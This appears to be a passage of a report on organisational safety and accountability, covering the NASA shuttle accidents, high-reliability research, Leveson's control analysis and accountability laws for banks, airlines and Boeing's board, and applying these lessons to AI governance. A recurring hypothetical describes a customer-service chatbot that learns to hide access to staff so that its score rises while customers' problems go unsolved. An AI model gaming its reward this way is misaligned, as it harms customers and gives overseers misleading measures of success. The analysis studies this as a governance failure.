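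An outside task group judged in 2005 that NASA had met the Columbia accident board's demand for a plan to reorganise. Seven of its members separately criticised NASA's leaders, who they thought still lacked rigour. The reorganisation was tested in June 2006, when the chief engineer and the head of safety both voted against the next launch because of the risk from foam. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them. They accepted his decision because the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged, and the flight landed safely. The landing doesn't prove that Griffin was right, just as earlier landings had not proved Challenger's booster seals safe. But the objections reached the administrator, who overruled them openly and would have had to answer for the result.

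### What independence costs

An independent authority slows decisions down. At the time of the Columbia accident, NASA listed 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and its crew, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. A panel that examined ten waivers a week would need more than six years to review them all. Its members would also have a reason to be too cautious, because they would share the blame for an accident but not for a missed launch date.

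Programme managers may also feel relieved of responsibility. If someone else has to approve every waiver, a manager can treat approval as proof of safety and stop asking questions. NASA tried to prevent this by stating in its project rules that the technical authority does not reduce the programme manager's own responsibility. A written rule can't guarantee that managers will follow it, but it removes an excuse. The board itself warned that extra layers of protection make an organisation more complicated and can create new ways to fail. This idea comes from Charles Perrow's theory of accidents, which the next section covers.

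### Who decided, and who paid

Four Thiokol managers, Mason, Lund, Kilminster and Calvin Wiggins, reversed the company's recommendation not to launch Challenger after Mulloy and Hardy of NASA pressed them to reconsider. Moore and Aldrich, more senior managers at NASA, let the launch proceed without knowing about the dispute. For Columbia, the shuttle programme's managers chose to treat foam strikes as a maintenance matter and refused requests for images of the possible damage.

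In both cases the engineers knew the most about the danger, though they could not say exactly how great it was. Mulloy and Reinartz had heard Thiokol's objections in full. Columbia's managers knew less, partly because they had turned down a chance to learn more.

Thiokol could have stopped Challenger's launch by keeping to its first recommendation, because Hardy had said he would not overrule it. The company therefore had an effective veto, which OpenAI's testers lacked, but the veto belonged to managers with a customer to please, not to the engineers who understood the seals. Columbia's Debris Assessment Team had no veto and could only ask for images.

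The Challenger and Columbia accidents killed fourteen astronauts, and no one was prosecuted for either. After McDonald and Boisjoly testified about the teleconference before the Challenger launch, Thiokol took away much of their work until members of Congress objected.

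## Research on high-reliability organisations and its use in machine-learning teams

The accidents at BP and NASA show how organisations come to ignore danger. In the mid-1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study what they called high-reliability organisations, which ran hazardous technology with far fewer serious accidents than expected. Some computer scientists now want the people who build and use AI to adopt the same habits. Whether AI developers and users should do so depends on how good the original evidence is, and on whether practices from an aircraft carrier suit a company that releases software every few weeks.

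### What the researchers saw on the flight deck

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied the US Navy's aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system, and Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility that runs a power grid and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that they relied on intensive case studies because researchers need to know roughly how an organisation works before they can use questionnaires to study it.

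*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes young and largely inexperienced crews launching and landing aircraft on a carrier's short, moving deck. Almost the whole crew changed about every 40 months. No manual explained how all the jobs fitted together, so people learned on board from experienced petty officers and from each other. When the Navy shortened one carrier's preparation by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish training in the middle of a difficult exercise, and the researchers thought the risks were visibly higher.

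The researchers found flight operations much less hierarchical than the formal orders and salutes they had expected. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to halt flights on seeing a danger, without first asking a superior. Officers might later review or criticise the decision, but they did not penalise a sailor for being wrong and often publicly praised one who was right.

In 1999 the organisational scholars Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld used this research to identify five traits of high-reliability organisations. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarises them for AI developers. The last column of the table shows how they apply to the cases described earlier.

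| Trait | What people do | What it could have meant in an earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Study near misses, and treat a quiet period as a reason to look harder | BP's managers investigate every startup that overfills the tower |
| Reluctance to simplify | Seek several explanations from people with different training | OpenAI's launch team finds out why its testers and its metrics disagree |
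| Sensitivity to operations | Keep a small group who always know what the system is doing | Uber's managers routinely check the videos of its operators |
| Commitment to resilience | Practise responding to surprises | OpenAI decides before a launch which version it would go back to |
| Under-specified structures | Let anyone halt operations, and spread news of anomalies widely | The dispute over Challenger's seals reaches the head of the shuttle programme |

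### Authority moves, but accountability does not

The fifth trait, which is similar to what Roberts calls "deference to expertise", is the most relevant to decision rights. In routine work, decisions follow the hierarchy. In emergencies and very busy periods, they move to whoever knows most about the problem, regardless of rank.

If a sailor sees a loose tool in the path of a landing aircraft, the sailor briefly has more authority over the landing than the captain, who is too far away to see the tool. But the captain is still accountable for the ship. One commanding officer told the researchers that a hundred things he had no control over "could go wrong and wreck my career". A sailor who halts the landing also has to explain the decision afterwards, without being punished for an honest mistake. Kroll and colleagues describe the general pattern as spreading responsibility for safety widely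 while assigning accountability for decisions clearly.

At the broadband company, an engineer might discover on a Saturday that the chatbot is telling customers they can leave without a fee. Under this arrangement, she could switch it off at once and explain why on Monday. The head of customer service would decide when to restore it, and would still have to answer to the board for having launched it. The company would need to agree this in advance, because if the engineer has to find a manager first, the chatbot may keep giving that answer all weekend. By contrast, as the decision on launching Challenger became urgent the night before, Thiokol's managers took it away from the engineers who understood the seals.

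### Objections to the theory

The sociologist Charles Perrow had already argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that good management cannot prevent every disaster. He was writing after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a control-room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed it had closed, misread what was happening in the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling water.

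Perrow thought two properties made such accidents unavoidable. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways nobody expects. In a tightly coupled system, each event quickly causes the next, leaving little time to intervene. He called accidents in systems with both properties "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, not because they are frequent. Extra safety devices can make such accidents more likely by adding parts that interact.

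He also doubted that managers could give people the freedom to improvise that complex problems require while keeping the strict central control that tight coupling requires. The carriers are the best evidence against this, because their crews switched between improvisation and central control. Their safety record does not refute his main claim, however, since a system that will eventually fail can still run safely for many years.

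The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of American nuclear weapons. He found a series of near misses in nuclear command, which had looked like a success for high-reliability theory because the military had never started a nuclear war by accident. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off sabotage alarms at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the wrong alarm, and pilots prepared to take off in nuclear-armed interceptors until an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

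The linked alarms were a safety measure, but they also created a new way to fail, as Perrow would have predicted. Defenders of high-reliability theory can reply that someone did stop the aircraft. But the incident makes it harder to treat a clean record as proof of good management.

A more basic weakness is that the researchers chose organisations that seemed to be doing well and then described what people did there. Suppose 20 organisations hold daily safety briefings and half of them have a serious accident. A researcher who visits only the ten without accidents will find briefings at every one and may conclude that briefings prevent accidents. Roberts concedes that most of the research "still selects on the dependent variable", the technical name for this mistake.

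If an organisation loses the high-reliability label whenever it has an accident, no accident can count against the theory. In 2001 the submarine USS Greeneville surfaced beneath a Japanese fishing training ship and killed nine people. According to APSF (2003), an anaesthesia safety newsletter, two crew members did not question their commanding officer, although their jobs required it, and the submarine went from high to low reliability "in a matter of hours".

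Reliability in one unit also does not protect the rest of an organisation. Pacific Gas and Electric, which owned the nuclear plant in the original research, also owned a gas pipeline that exploded in San Bruno, California, in 2010. *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World* reports a gap between the theory and actual practice even in air traffic control.

The case studies are therefore good evidence that an organisation can combine strict hierarchy with a junior person's right to stop work, but much weaker evidence about how many accidents this prevents. Some individual practices have better support. Kroll and colleagues cite research showing that team training can substantially improve safety when it helps people overcome barriers such as rank.

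### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who pioneered system safety, objects to the emphasis on reliability because every part of a system can work as designed and the whole can still cause harm. She argues that an accident happens when the people and devices controlling a system fail to enforce the limits that keep it safe, and that investigators should ask why they failed.

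*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) sets out four conditions for control. A controller, human or machine, needs a goal that includes the safety limits, the power to act, a way to observe what is happening, and an adequate model of how the process works. The operators at Three Mile Island could act, but the light misled them about the valve's position. When these conditions are not met, a controller may take a harmful action, omit a necessary one, act at the wrong time, or stop too early or too late.

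Leveson's method for finding such failures in advance is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Analysts first list the losses they want to avoid, then draw a control structure, which shows who directs whom and what information comes back. For each instruction or decision, they work out when it would be unsafe and what could lead someone to make it.

In the broadband company example, the loss is that customers leave with their problems unsolved. The table traces the third version of the company's chatbot, which made staff hard to reach, from the board down to the training team.

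| Controller | Controls | By deciding | Hears back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Chief operating officer | Whether to approve the cost target | Total cost of customer service |
| Chief operating officer | Head of customer service | To cut the cost of each enquiry by 30% | Cost of each enquiry |
| Head of customer service | Product team | Whether to launch | Share of conversations that end without staff |
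| Product team | Training team | What the score rewards and what counts as a pass | Test results, and the same share in an A/B test |
| Training team | Chatbot | How to apply the reward signal | The score |

With the third version, the training team sees a higher score, the head of customer service sees fewer transfers, and the board sees lower costs, but nobody learns whether the customers' problems were solved. Conversations that ended without either a member of staff or a solution rose from 60 in every 1,000 with the second version to 240 with the third, and all of these count as successes in the last column.

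The company could supply the missing feedback by counting customers who return with the same problem within two weeks. If half of those with unsolved problems came back, the count would rise from 30 to 120 per 1,000 conversations. But someone who can act on the number has to see it. The training team could change the reward signal but not the cost target. The head of customer service could withdraw the chatbot, but he is judged on costs. The board should therefore see the number too, and the company should set a rule beforehand, such as withdrawing any version that exceeds 50 returns per 1,000 conversations.

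People can also receive the right feedback and explain it away. Kroll and colleagues describe how the risk department at Silicon Valley Bank ran a test showing that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates, and responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which helped start the run that destroyed it.

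Leveson's approach also addresses Perrow's worry about extra safety devices. Kroll and colleagues argue that a new control can help if analysts derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and check it against that model. Removing the hazard is better still, because it reduces both the risk and the complexity. The broadband company could always keep a button for reaching staff on the screen, so that no version of the chatbot could learn to hide it.

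The method's results depend on what the analysts include. If they had listed only financial losses, they would not have noticed the missing feedback. Kroll and colleagues warn that a detailed analysis also makes it easier to mistake a pass for proof of safety.

### Who gets the protection of a just culture?

Much of the feedback in an organisation comes from people admitting that something went wrong. If a nurse is punished for reporting that she gave the wrong dose, her colleagues will learn to keep quiet. A just culture is a policy that protects people who report honest errors but still allows punishment for recklessness. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who wrote *Just Culture* (2007), pointed out that somebody has to decide whether an error was honest or reckless. That person usually knows how badly things turned out, and a choice that looked ordinary at the time can look reckless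 afterwards. Dekker therefore thought it mattered a great deal who had the power to decide.

Critics worry that such policies can shield senior people. Managers write the rules and usually apply them to frontline mistakes, such as a missed step in a checklist, but seldom to budget cuts or bonus formulas. Executives can also describe a failure as systemic to avoid explaining their own part in designing the system.

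A just culture should protect a data engineer who mislabels 500 training examples and reports the mistake. But if a vice president knows a model has failed a safety test and launches it anyway to meet a deadline, a review that records this as "a gap in the process" protects the wrong person. If he had honestly misread the test result, he would deserve the same protection as the engineer. Asking both of them what they knew and what they could have done would reveal the difference. When the decision-maker is senior to the reviewers, an outsider should ask these questions.

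The policy also need not weaken accountability in Bovens's sense, because people can be protected from punishment for an honest error and still have a duty to explain it. An organisation that also drops the duty to explain will learn less from its mistakes.

### What AI staff say about their own companies

Dietterich wants AI systems and the people who use them to function together as high-reliability organisations. He proposes that AI systems monitor for anomalies and near misses, and for signs of complacency or overconfidence in the human team. A system that detected such signs would have the power to halt operations, which is something like the sailor's right to stop flights. Dietterich does not test whether a system could detect complacency reliably.

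His more practical proposal is that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot become reliable. His example is face recognition by the South Wales police, who caught 234 wanted people at 15 events but also had 2,451 false alarms, meaning 91.3% of the alarms were wrong. Officers with time to check each alarm might use such a system safely, but an officer wearing a body camera and facing someone thought to be armed could not.

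Dobbe proposes that developers analyse hazards across the whole setting in which people use a system, including the institutions around it. He applies the four conditions for control to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, and concludes that the algorithmic system involved met none of them. His diagnosis is persuasive, though it was easier to make once the harm was known.

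Two interview studies give some idea of how far AI companies were from these proposals. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations, mostly in late 2019, about their work on fairness and other possible harms of AI. Eleven did this work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and some struggled to get credit for it in performance reviews. Employers most commonly judged them on delivering work that brought in revenue. One interviewee said that people who raised a concern about fairness would be asked "Whose job is this?"

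Several practitioners said that their seniority was why colleagues listened to their concerns. On an aircraft carrier's deck, by contrast, knowledge of the danger matters more than rank. When Rakova and colleagues presented their early findings at a workshop, several groups there called for a power to veto an AI system without being overruled.

For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies in the summer of 2022. Four of the companies had formal ethics review teams or programmes by then. The reviewers often worked outside the product teams and were not rewarded for launches, which gave them some independence. But they had to persuade the product teams to fix what they found, and some people who assessed a component had no power to act on the results. It was sometimes unclear whether researchers or product managers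 were responsible for checking a dataset. One programme manager said that teams making these decisions without guidance worried, "If I'm wrong, am I liable?"

Rismani and colleagues also showed the participants Leveson's method and an older one, Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, which scores each possible failure by its severity, its likelihood and how easily people could detect it. The participants liked the structure of both methods, but one product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies would need to hire a new type of person. The participants heard an introduction of about five minutes to each method and discussed it for about ten, so the study records their first impressions and doesn't test whether either method works.

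Both studies found participants partly through personal recommendations, and most interviewees worked in North America. The studies are good evidence that unclear ownership and launch incentives were familiar problems, but they cannot show how common these problems were or whether AI companies have since solved them.

### Why copying the practices may not be enough

Kroll and colleagues warn companies against treating culture as a tool. They borrow a comparison from the sociologist Susan Silbey, who criticised engineers for thinking of culture as an operating system they can install. People's habits depend on what their organisation rewards, who has power and what has happened to people who objected.

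Experiments on teams have found that an appointed devil's advocate has limited effect when colleagues know the disagreement is staged. Even a sincere critic may achieve little without independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and influence over the decision. Kroll and colleagues therefore distinguish permission to raise a concern from an agreement, made beforehand, that the concern will decide the outcome. OpenAI's Model Behavior team was allowed to raise concerns but had no such agreement.

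AI companies also differ from the original organisations in ways that limit what they can copy:

- **Unclear hazards.** Everyone on a carrier knows what a crash is. The participants in Rismani and colleagues' study defined the risks of AI variously as harm to users, breaches of company principles and violations of human rights. One said that nobody could tell whether some risks were 10% or 90% likely. A general-purpose chatbot is especially difficult because people use it for so many things.
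- **Fast releases.** A carrier's crew spends many weeks practising before a deployment, and even two weeks less caused visible strain. A company that changes its chatbot every few weeks has little time to learn how one version fails before it releases the next.
- **Few shared records.** Aviation and medicine have systems that protect people who report mistakes, so one organisation can learn from another's. People interviewed by Rakova and colleagues hoped that AI companies would one day share their failures in this way.
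- **Competition.** The Berkeley researchers studied a navy, a government agency and a regulated utility. None of them risked losing its customers to a rival that released a new product sooner, whereas OpenAI's head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over exactly that kind of pressure.

Roberts explains that high-reliability organisations avoid learning by trial and error because their first error may be their last. Software companies have an advantage here, since they can often withdraw a bad chatbot within a day. Trial and error is a sensible way to improve a chatbot's tone or layout, but a poor way to learn how it responds to someone who is suicidal, because withdrawing it will not undo the harm. Companies could therefore keep releasing low-risk changes quickly and reserve the slower, stricter practices for changes whose effects they might be unable to reverse.

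It is still unclear how much these practices would improve safety in AI companies. Kroll and colleagues (2026) call the validation of new governance practices a critical open problem. They say there is little research on whether even the popular practice of documenting datasets and models helps people communicate risks better.

A large company could run a useful trial by choosing 20 of its 40 product teams at random, letting their testers delay any launch by a week, and comparing the two groups after a year. Serious accidents would probably be too rare to compare, so the researchers would have to rely on smaller problems, such as withdrawn releases and repeat complaints, and collect them in the same way from every team. If they relied on what employees chose to report, the teams whose testers could delay launches might appear less safe simply because people there had become more willing to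 report problems.

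## Laws that make named people answer: banks, airlines and company boards

Most companies don't have to decide who will answer for a choice until it has gone wrong, and by then everyone involved has a reason to blame someone else. British financial regulation and American aviation rules require organisations to name that person in advance. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, instead lets shareholders sue directors who made no serious attempt to oversee the company's main risks.

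### Britain's regime for senior managers

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began in 2016 in response to the 2008 financial crisis. A parliamentary commission had concluded in 2013 that top bankers avoided blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The regime first covered banks and later spread to most other financial firms. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) enforce it. The PRA is responsible for the soundness of banks and insurers, and the FCA for how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

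The UK's Senior Managers Regime lists senior management functions, such as chief executive, head of internal audit and chair of the risk committee. Before appointing someone to one of these, a firm must assess whether the person is fit for the job and then get a regulator's approval. A catch-all function, SMF18, covers the most senior person in charge of an area if that person holds no other function on the list.

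Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what that person answers for. The firm also keeps a responsibilities map, a single document showing how responsibilities are divided and who reports to whom. If two statements cover the bank's computer systems, or none does, the map should show this before anything goes wrong.

The last element is a duty under the regulators' conduct rules: a senior manager must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business follows the rules. Under a similar duty in statute, a regulator can act against a manager only if the firm broke a rule in the manager's area and the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have been expected to take to prevent it.

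Parliament had originally reversed the burden of proof in a 2013 law. A senior manager whose area broke the rules would have been guilty of misconduct unless they could show they had taken reasonable steps. The Treasury abandoned this "presumption of responsibility" in 2015, before it took effect. The government was about to extend the regime to tens of thousands of other firms, many of them small, and thought the presumption would be disproportionate for them. Bankers had also complained that it would deter good candidates, and critics saw its removal as a concession to the banks. Lawyers had questioned whether the presumption was compatible with the right to a fair hearing.

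As with NASA's launch reviews, the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is incomplete. A manager who kept no records would have lost under the presumption, but without it the regulator loses if it can't establish what the manager did. The presumption would probably have led to more convictions of careless managers, but it would also have given careful ones a strong reason to document everything, and firms already complain about the paperwork.

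### The chief information officer who vouched for a supplier

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, once ran on the computer systems of its former parent, Lloyds. The Spanish bank Sabadell took TSB over in 2015 and expected to save money by moving it to a version of Sabadell's own system. TSB made the move over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. Online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did technology in its 550 branches. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB didn't fully resolve it until December.

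In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, over the bank's migration to a new IT system. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) shows how the regime's documents identified him as accountable. Abarca held the senior management function SMF18. According to his statement of responsibilities, he designed and managed the migration, and the bank's register of major risks listed him as the owner of the risk that it would cause "operational instability". He was also responsible for TSB's relationship with SABIS, the Sabadell subsidiary that was building the new system and would run it. Under the responsibilities map, executives remained accountable for their part of the migration "even where delegation has been made".

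SABIS relied on 85 other companies, four of which it considered critical. TSB had no contracts with them, so it had to rely on SABIS to learn whether they were ready. The notice shows how their assurances reached the board.

| April 2018 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4th | SABIS asks its critical suppliers to confirm that they are ready |
| 5th | SABIS writes to Abarca that it expects to be ready by the 19th, although some tests are unfinished and one supplier has not replied |
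| 10th | The last supplier replies, on the day TSB's board meets to decide whether to give up its fallback option with Lloyds |
| 17th | SABIS's remaining tests finish, and Abarca attests in writing that SABIS is prepared |
| 18th | The board receives a 972-page memo recommending that TSB go ahead |
| 20th to 22nd | TSB migrates, with practically no way of going back |

All but one of the suppliers' confirmations listed tests or tasks still to be done. Abarca knew work was outstanding, but he did not ask for updated confirmations or check whether SABIS had questioned what its suppliers told it. The board never saw SABIS's letter and relied on one paragraph from Abarca, which ended, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon."

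Abarca gave the board an assurance based on a supplier's expectation, without obtaining enough evidence for it. He also had earlier reasons to doubt SABIS. TSB had moved a few services first, including its mobile app and cash machines, and all had run into problems. Abarca helped write a report on those problems in October 2017, but he did not ensure that TSB formally reassessed whether SABIS could deliver the rest. He was chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company until he joined TSB. The PRA did not allege a conflict of interest, but a board that relies on one person's word about a supplier should think carefully before choosing the supplier's former head.

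The PRA set Abarca's fine at 15% of his £777,357 income for the 2017–18 tax year, or £116,600, then reduced it by 30% because he settled early. He paid £81,620, about five and a half weeks' income. The PRA had already fined the bank £18.9 million. The PRA did not find that Abarca had acted dishonestly, deliberately or recklessly, and it acknowledged that he had been instrumental in postponing the migration from its original date in November 2017.

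The case is unusual among those described so far because a regulator punished a senior person for failing to ask questions. The direct causes of the breakdown were mostly errors in configuration, capacity and coding, and hundreds of people must have contributed to them. The PRA didn't have to find out who made each error, because TSB had recorded two years earlier who was responsible for the supplier. No such record has identified who at Uber approved removing the second operator, or who at OpenAI approved the April 2025 release.

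The case also shows a limit of the regime. The PRA fined the person who had vouched for SABIS without checking properly, but the fine did not settle whether the deadline was sensible. Sabadell had set the original timetable because it wanted the savings, and the board approved the decision to proceed.

### Few fines and a large bill

Published penalties against senior managers have been rare. The first was in 2018, when Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, was fined £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* reports that the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022. The law firm expected more fines within two years, but few followed. The small number of penalties doesn't show whether the regime works, because managers may be behaving better knowing they could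 be fined, or regulators may find it too hard to prove what reasonable steps would have been.

Most of the evidence on behaviour comes from asking the industry. The FCA's *CP25/21* (2025) reports that respondents to an earlier consultation generally agreed the regime was meeting its objectives. Firms have an interest in telling their regulator that its rules have improved them, although they have been willing to criticise the cost. Researchers would learn more by comparing similar decisions inside and outside the regime, but no such comparison has become a standard reference.

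Complaints about cost are better documented. The FCA puts the cost of compliance at £434.5 million a year, according to Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026). Much of it comes from the Certification Regime, under which firms must confirm every year that staff below senior manager level are fit for roles that could cause significant harm. In HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), a response to a consultation, large firms describe thousands of individual assessments a year, and several respondents say the certificate has become a formality. Firms must also update statements of responsibilities when someone covers a role temporarily or a reporting line changes. Some say personal accountability itself puts off foreign candidates, especially Americans.

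Most of the 58 respondents were firms or their trade bodies, which bear the cost of certification. A small minority argued that certification supports a culture of individual accountability below senior management. Their argument deserves some weight, because the people who choose metrics and tests often work at that level. But certifying each year that an analyst is honest and competent would not show whether she had chosen a bad metric.

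### Who answers for a bank's AI?

British financial regulators have no separate rulebook for AI, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes in an article on senior managers' liability. They also have not created a senior management function for it. The senior manager who runs a part of a bank's business is responsible for its use of AI, alongside the managers responsible for the bank's technology and risk controls.

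Suppose a bank had launched the chatbot described earlier, including the third version, which made staff hard to reach. The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for their retail customers, and the head of retail banking is responsible for customer service. An investigator could question him without finding out which engineer chose transfers to staff as the score. She could ask whether he knew what counted as a success under that score, whether anyone tracked customers who came back with the same problem, and what he did with the answers. He would have a good defence if he had asked and received a careful but mistaken answer, but not if he had looked only at the savings.

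This is how the rules ought to apply, but they are untested here, as no senior manager is known to have been fined over an AI system. It is also unclear how much a manager would need to understand about how the system was trained. BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say* reports that in January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the regulators' approach to AI and urged them to abandon what it called "wait and see". According to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026), the committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on consumer protection and the level of assurance it expects from senior managers for harm caused through AI.

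The regulators' replies appeared in April. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA pointed to its work with industry, a testing service where firms can try out AI, and a 2024 document on how its existing rules apply. One advantage of existing rules is that a manager can't escape them by arguing that a system doesn't count as AI. But the committee had asked what a manager must do to be reasonably sure of an AI system, and a list of applicable rules doesn't answer that. Abarca's case gives a partial answer, because it suggests that a supplier's statement that its model is ready would not be enough.

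### Lighter rules from 2027

The government and the regulators want to halve the regime's administrative burden. A bill introduced in May 2026 would move much of the detail from statute into the regulators' rulebooks, and on 22 October the FCA and PRA published proposals for using that freedom. The proposals would abolish the Certification Regime and require firms only to notify the regulators, rather than get approval in advance, for some functions, including the head of internal audit and the chair of the risk committee. Travers Smith's *FCA SMCR Review* (2026) forecasts that the final rules will be published in the first half of 2027 and the changes will take effect in the second half.

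The core of the regime would remain. Notified managers would have the same duties as approved ones, and firms would still have to keep their statements and maps up to date, but they would no longer have to send each revision to the regulators. Dropping that requirement seems a reasonable way to reduce paperwork, provided that firms keep dated copies of old versions. An investigator needs to know who was responsible on the day of a decision, and a document that the firm can quietly rewrite afterwards is poor evidence of that.

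The plan to remove SMF18, the function Abarca held, could matter more for AI. Regulators think firms have overused it, according to National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms* (2026). That article says the change would affect only firms that the FCA alone regulates, but A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026) says it would reach firms regulated by both the FCA and the PRA, including banks. Anyone who loses the function would have to pass its responsibilities to another senior manager. If a bank's head of AI held SMF18, responsibility for the bank's models might move to an executive who has more power over budgets but knows less about how the models work.

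Advance approval also lets a regulator reject unsuitable candidates. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports lawyers' warnings about losing that check. The risk is probably modest, since regulators could still intervene after an appointment.

### The accountable executive in aviation

US aviation rules require one accountable person at the top, whereas a British bank can divide responsibilities among many senior managers. Federal regulations (14 CFR Part 5) require airlines to run a safety management system, like the one Uber had begun to build for its self-driving unit. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted the rule for airlines in 2015 and extended it in 2024 to other companies, including charter operators and some aircraft manufacturers.

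Each company must identify an "accountable executive". Whatever their job title, this person must have final authority over the operations, control the money and staff needed for them, and retain ultimate responsibility for their safety. The executive must also sign the company's safety policy, regularly review its safety performance and order corrective action when performance is poor. Other managers run the safety system from day to day and must report to the executive regularly, which makes it hard for the executive to claim not to have known about a problem.

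Because the accountable executive must control the budget, a company cannot give the title to a safety director who has to ask others for funds. Under a rule like Part 5, the leader of the Texas City refinery could not have held the title, because executives in London controlled the money. BP would have had to name one of those executives, who would have received regular reports on safety as well as on costs.

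Part 5 also requires companies to specify which levels of management may accept a safety risk. Under a similar rule, the broadband company would have had to write down who could decide that one wrong answer in ten was acceptable.

The rule is weaker on consequences, because it sets no separate penalty for an accountable executive whose airline has an accident. The FAA normally acts against the company, which it can fine or stop from operating. Those penalties are serious, but the executive may not suffer personally. The role's effect on safety is also hard to measure, because US airlines already had very few fatal accidents before 2015.

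### Boeing's directors and the 737 MAX

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. Together the crashes killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS responded to a faulty reading from a single sensor by repeatedly pushing the aircraft's nose down.

Boeing's shareholders sued its directors in Delaware for failing to oversee safety. This was a derivative suit, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company. The duty they relied on comes from the 1996 *Caremark* case. Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed in 2006 that directors can breach it by failing to set up any system for reporting a major risk to the board, or by consciously ignoring the warnings such a system produces. Either way, the shareholders have to show bad faith, not just the kind of carelessness that was enough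 to fine Abarca.

In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed the main claim against Boeing's directors to proceed. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not discuss it regularly. Its audit committee handled risk but focused on finances. No procedure required managers to report safety problems to the directors, who heard about the 737 MAX mainly in terms of production schedules and revenue. The board waited more than three weeks after the Lion Air crash to hold a call about it, and attendance was optional.

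The directors pointed out that Boeing had safety processes and worked closely with the FAA, which had certified the aircraft. Zurn replied that the duty concerns what the board itself does to stay informed. Safety is "mission critical" for an aircraft maker, so the directors had to make their own effort to monitor it. Occasional reports from managers did not count as a monitoring system. She also found it reasonable to infer that the directors knew they were falling short, partly because they had publicly claimed to have monitored safety in ways they had not.

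The shareholders could make such specific allegations because Delaware law had let them inspect Boeing's internal records before suing. Gaps in those records helped them, because if board minutes never mention safety, a judge can infer that the board didn't discuss it. Since 2025, Delaware has largely limited these inspections to formal documents such as minutes and board papers, which will make some future cases harder to prepare.

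Zurn ruled only that the allegations were strong enough for the case to go forward. The directors settled that November for $237.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. Their insurers paid the money to Boeing, so none of it went to the families of the people who died. Boeing also agreed to add a director with expertise in aviation or product safety and to appoint an ombudsman for employees who do certification work on the FAA's behalf.

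The judge in *Caremark* called failure of oversight "possibly the most difficult" theory in corporate law on which to win a judgment, and courts still dismiss most such suits before trial. They are also reluctant to treat a bad business decision as a failure of oversight. In 2009 a Delaware court dismissed shareholders' claims against Citigroup's directors over the bank's losses on subprime mortgages, because the shareholders were really objecting that the directors had misjudged a business risk.

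That distinction makes the law a poor way to challenge a choice of objective. A board that approves daily use as a chatbot's main target has made a business decision, and shareholders who argued only that the target was unwise would probably lose. They would have a better case if the board had no way to learn that the product was injuring people, or had learned of it and done nothing. The duty of oversight can also reach people whom other claims miss, because a director can breach it by failing to look for harm. The families who sued Zuckerberg, by contrast, had to show that he took part in concealing the risks to children.

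### Three ways to make someone answer

| | British senior manager | US accountable executive | Delaware director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is named | The person approved for each senior function | One person who controls operations, money and staff | No one in particular, since the whole board shares the duty |
| What must be shown | That the manager did not take reasonable steps | That the company broke the safety rules, with no separate test for the executive | That directors acted in bad faith |
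| Who brings the case | A financial regulator | The FAA, normally against the company | Shareholders, on the company's behalf |
| What the person risks | A fine or a ban from the industry | Mostly their job and reputation, as Part 5 sets no personal penalty | Damages, which insurers usually pay, and loss of reputation |

The British regime has the most realistic standard of proof, because poor decisions about metrics usually come from carelessness or pressure rather than bad faith. The aviation rule best ensures that the named person can pay for a remedy. A company could combine them by giving one executive control of a product's budget and release date, recording that they are responsible for its objectives, and letting an outsider ask later what steps the executive took.

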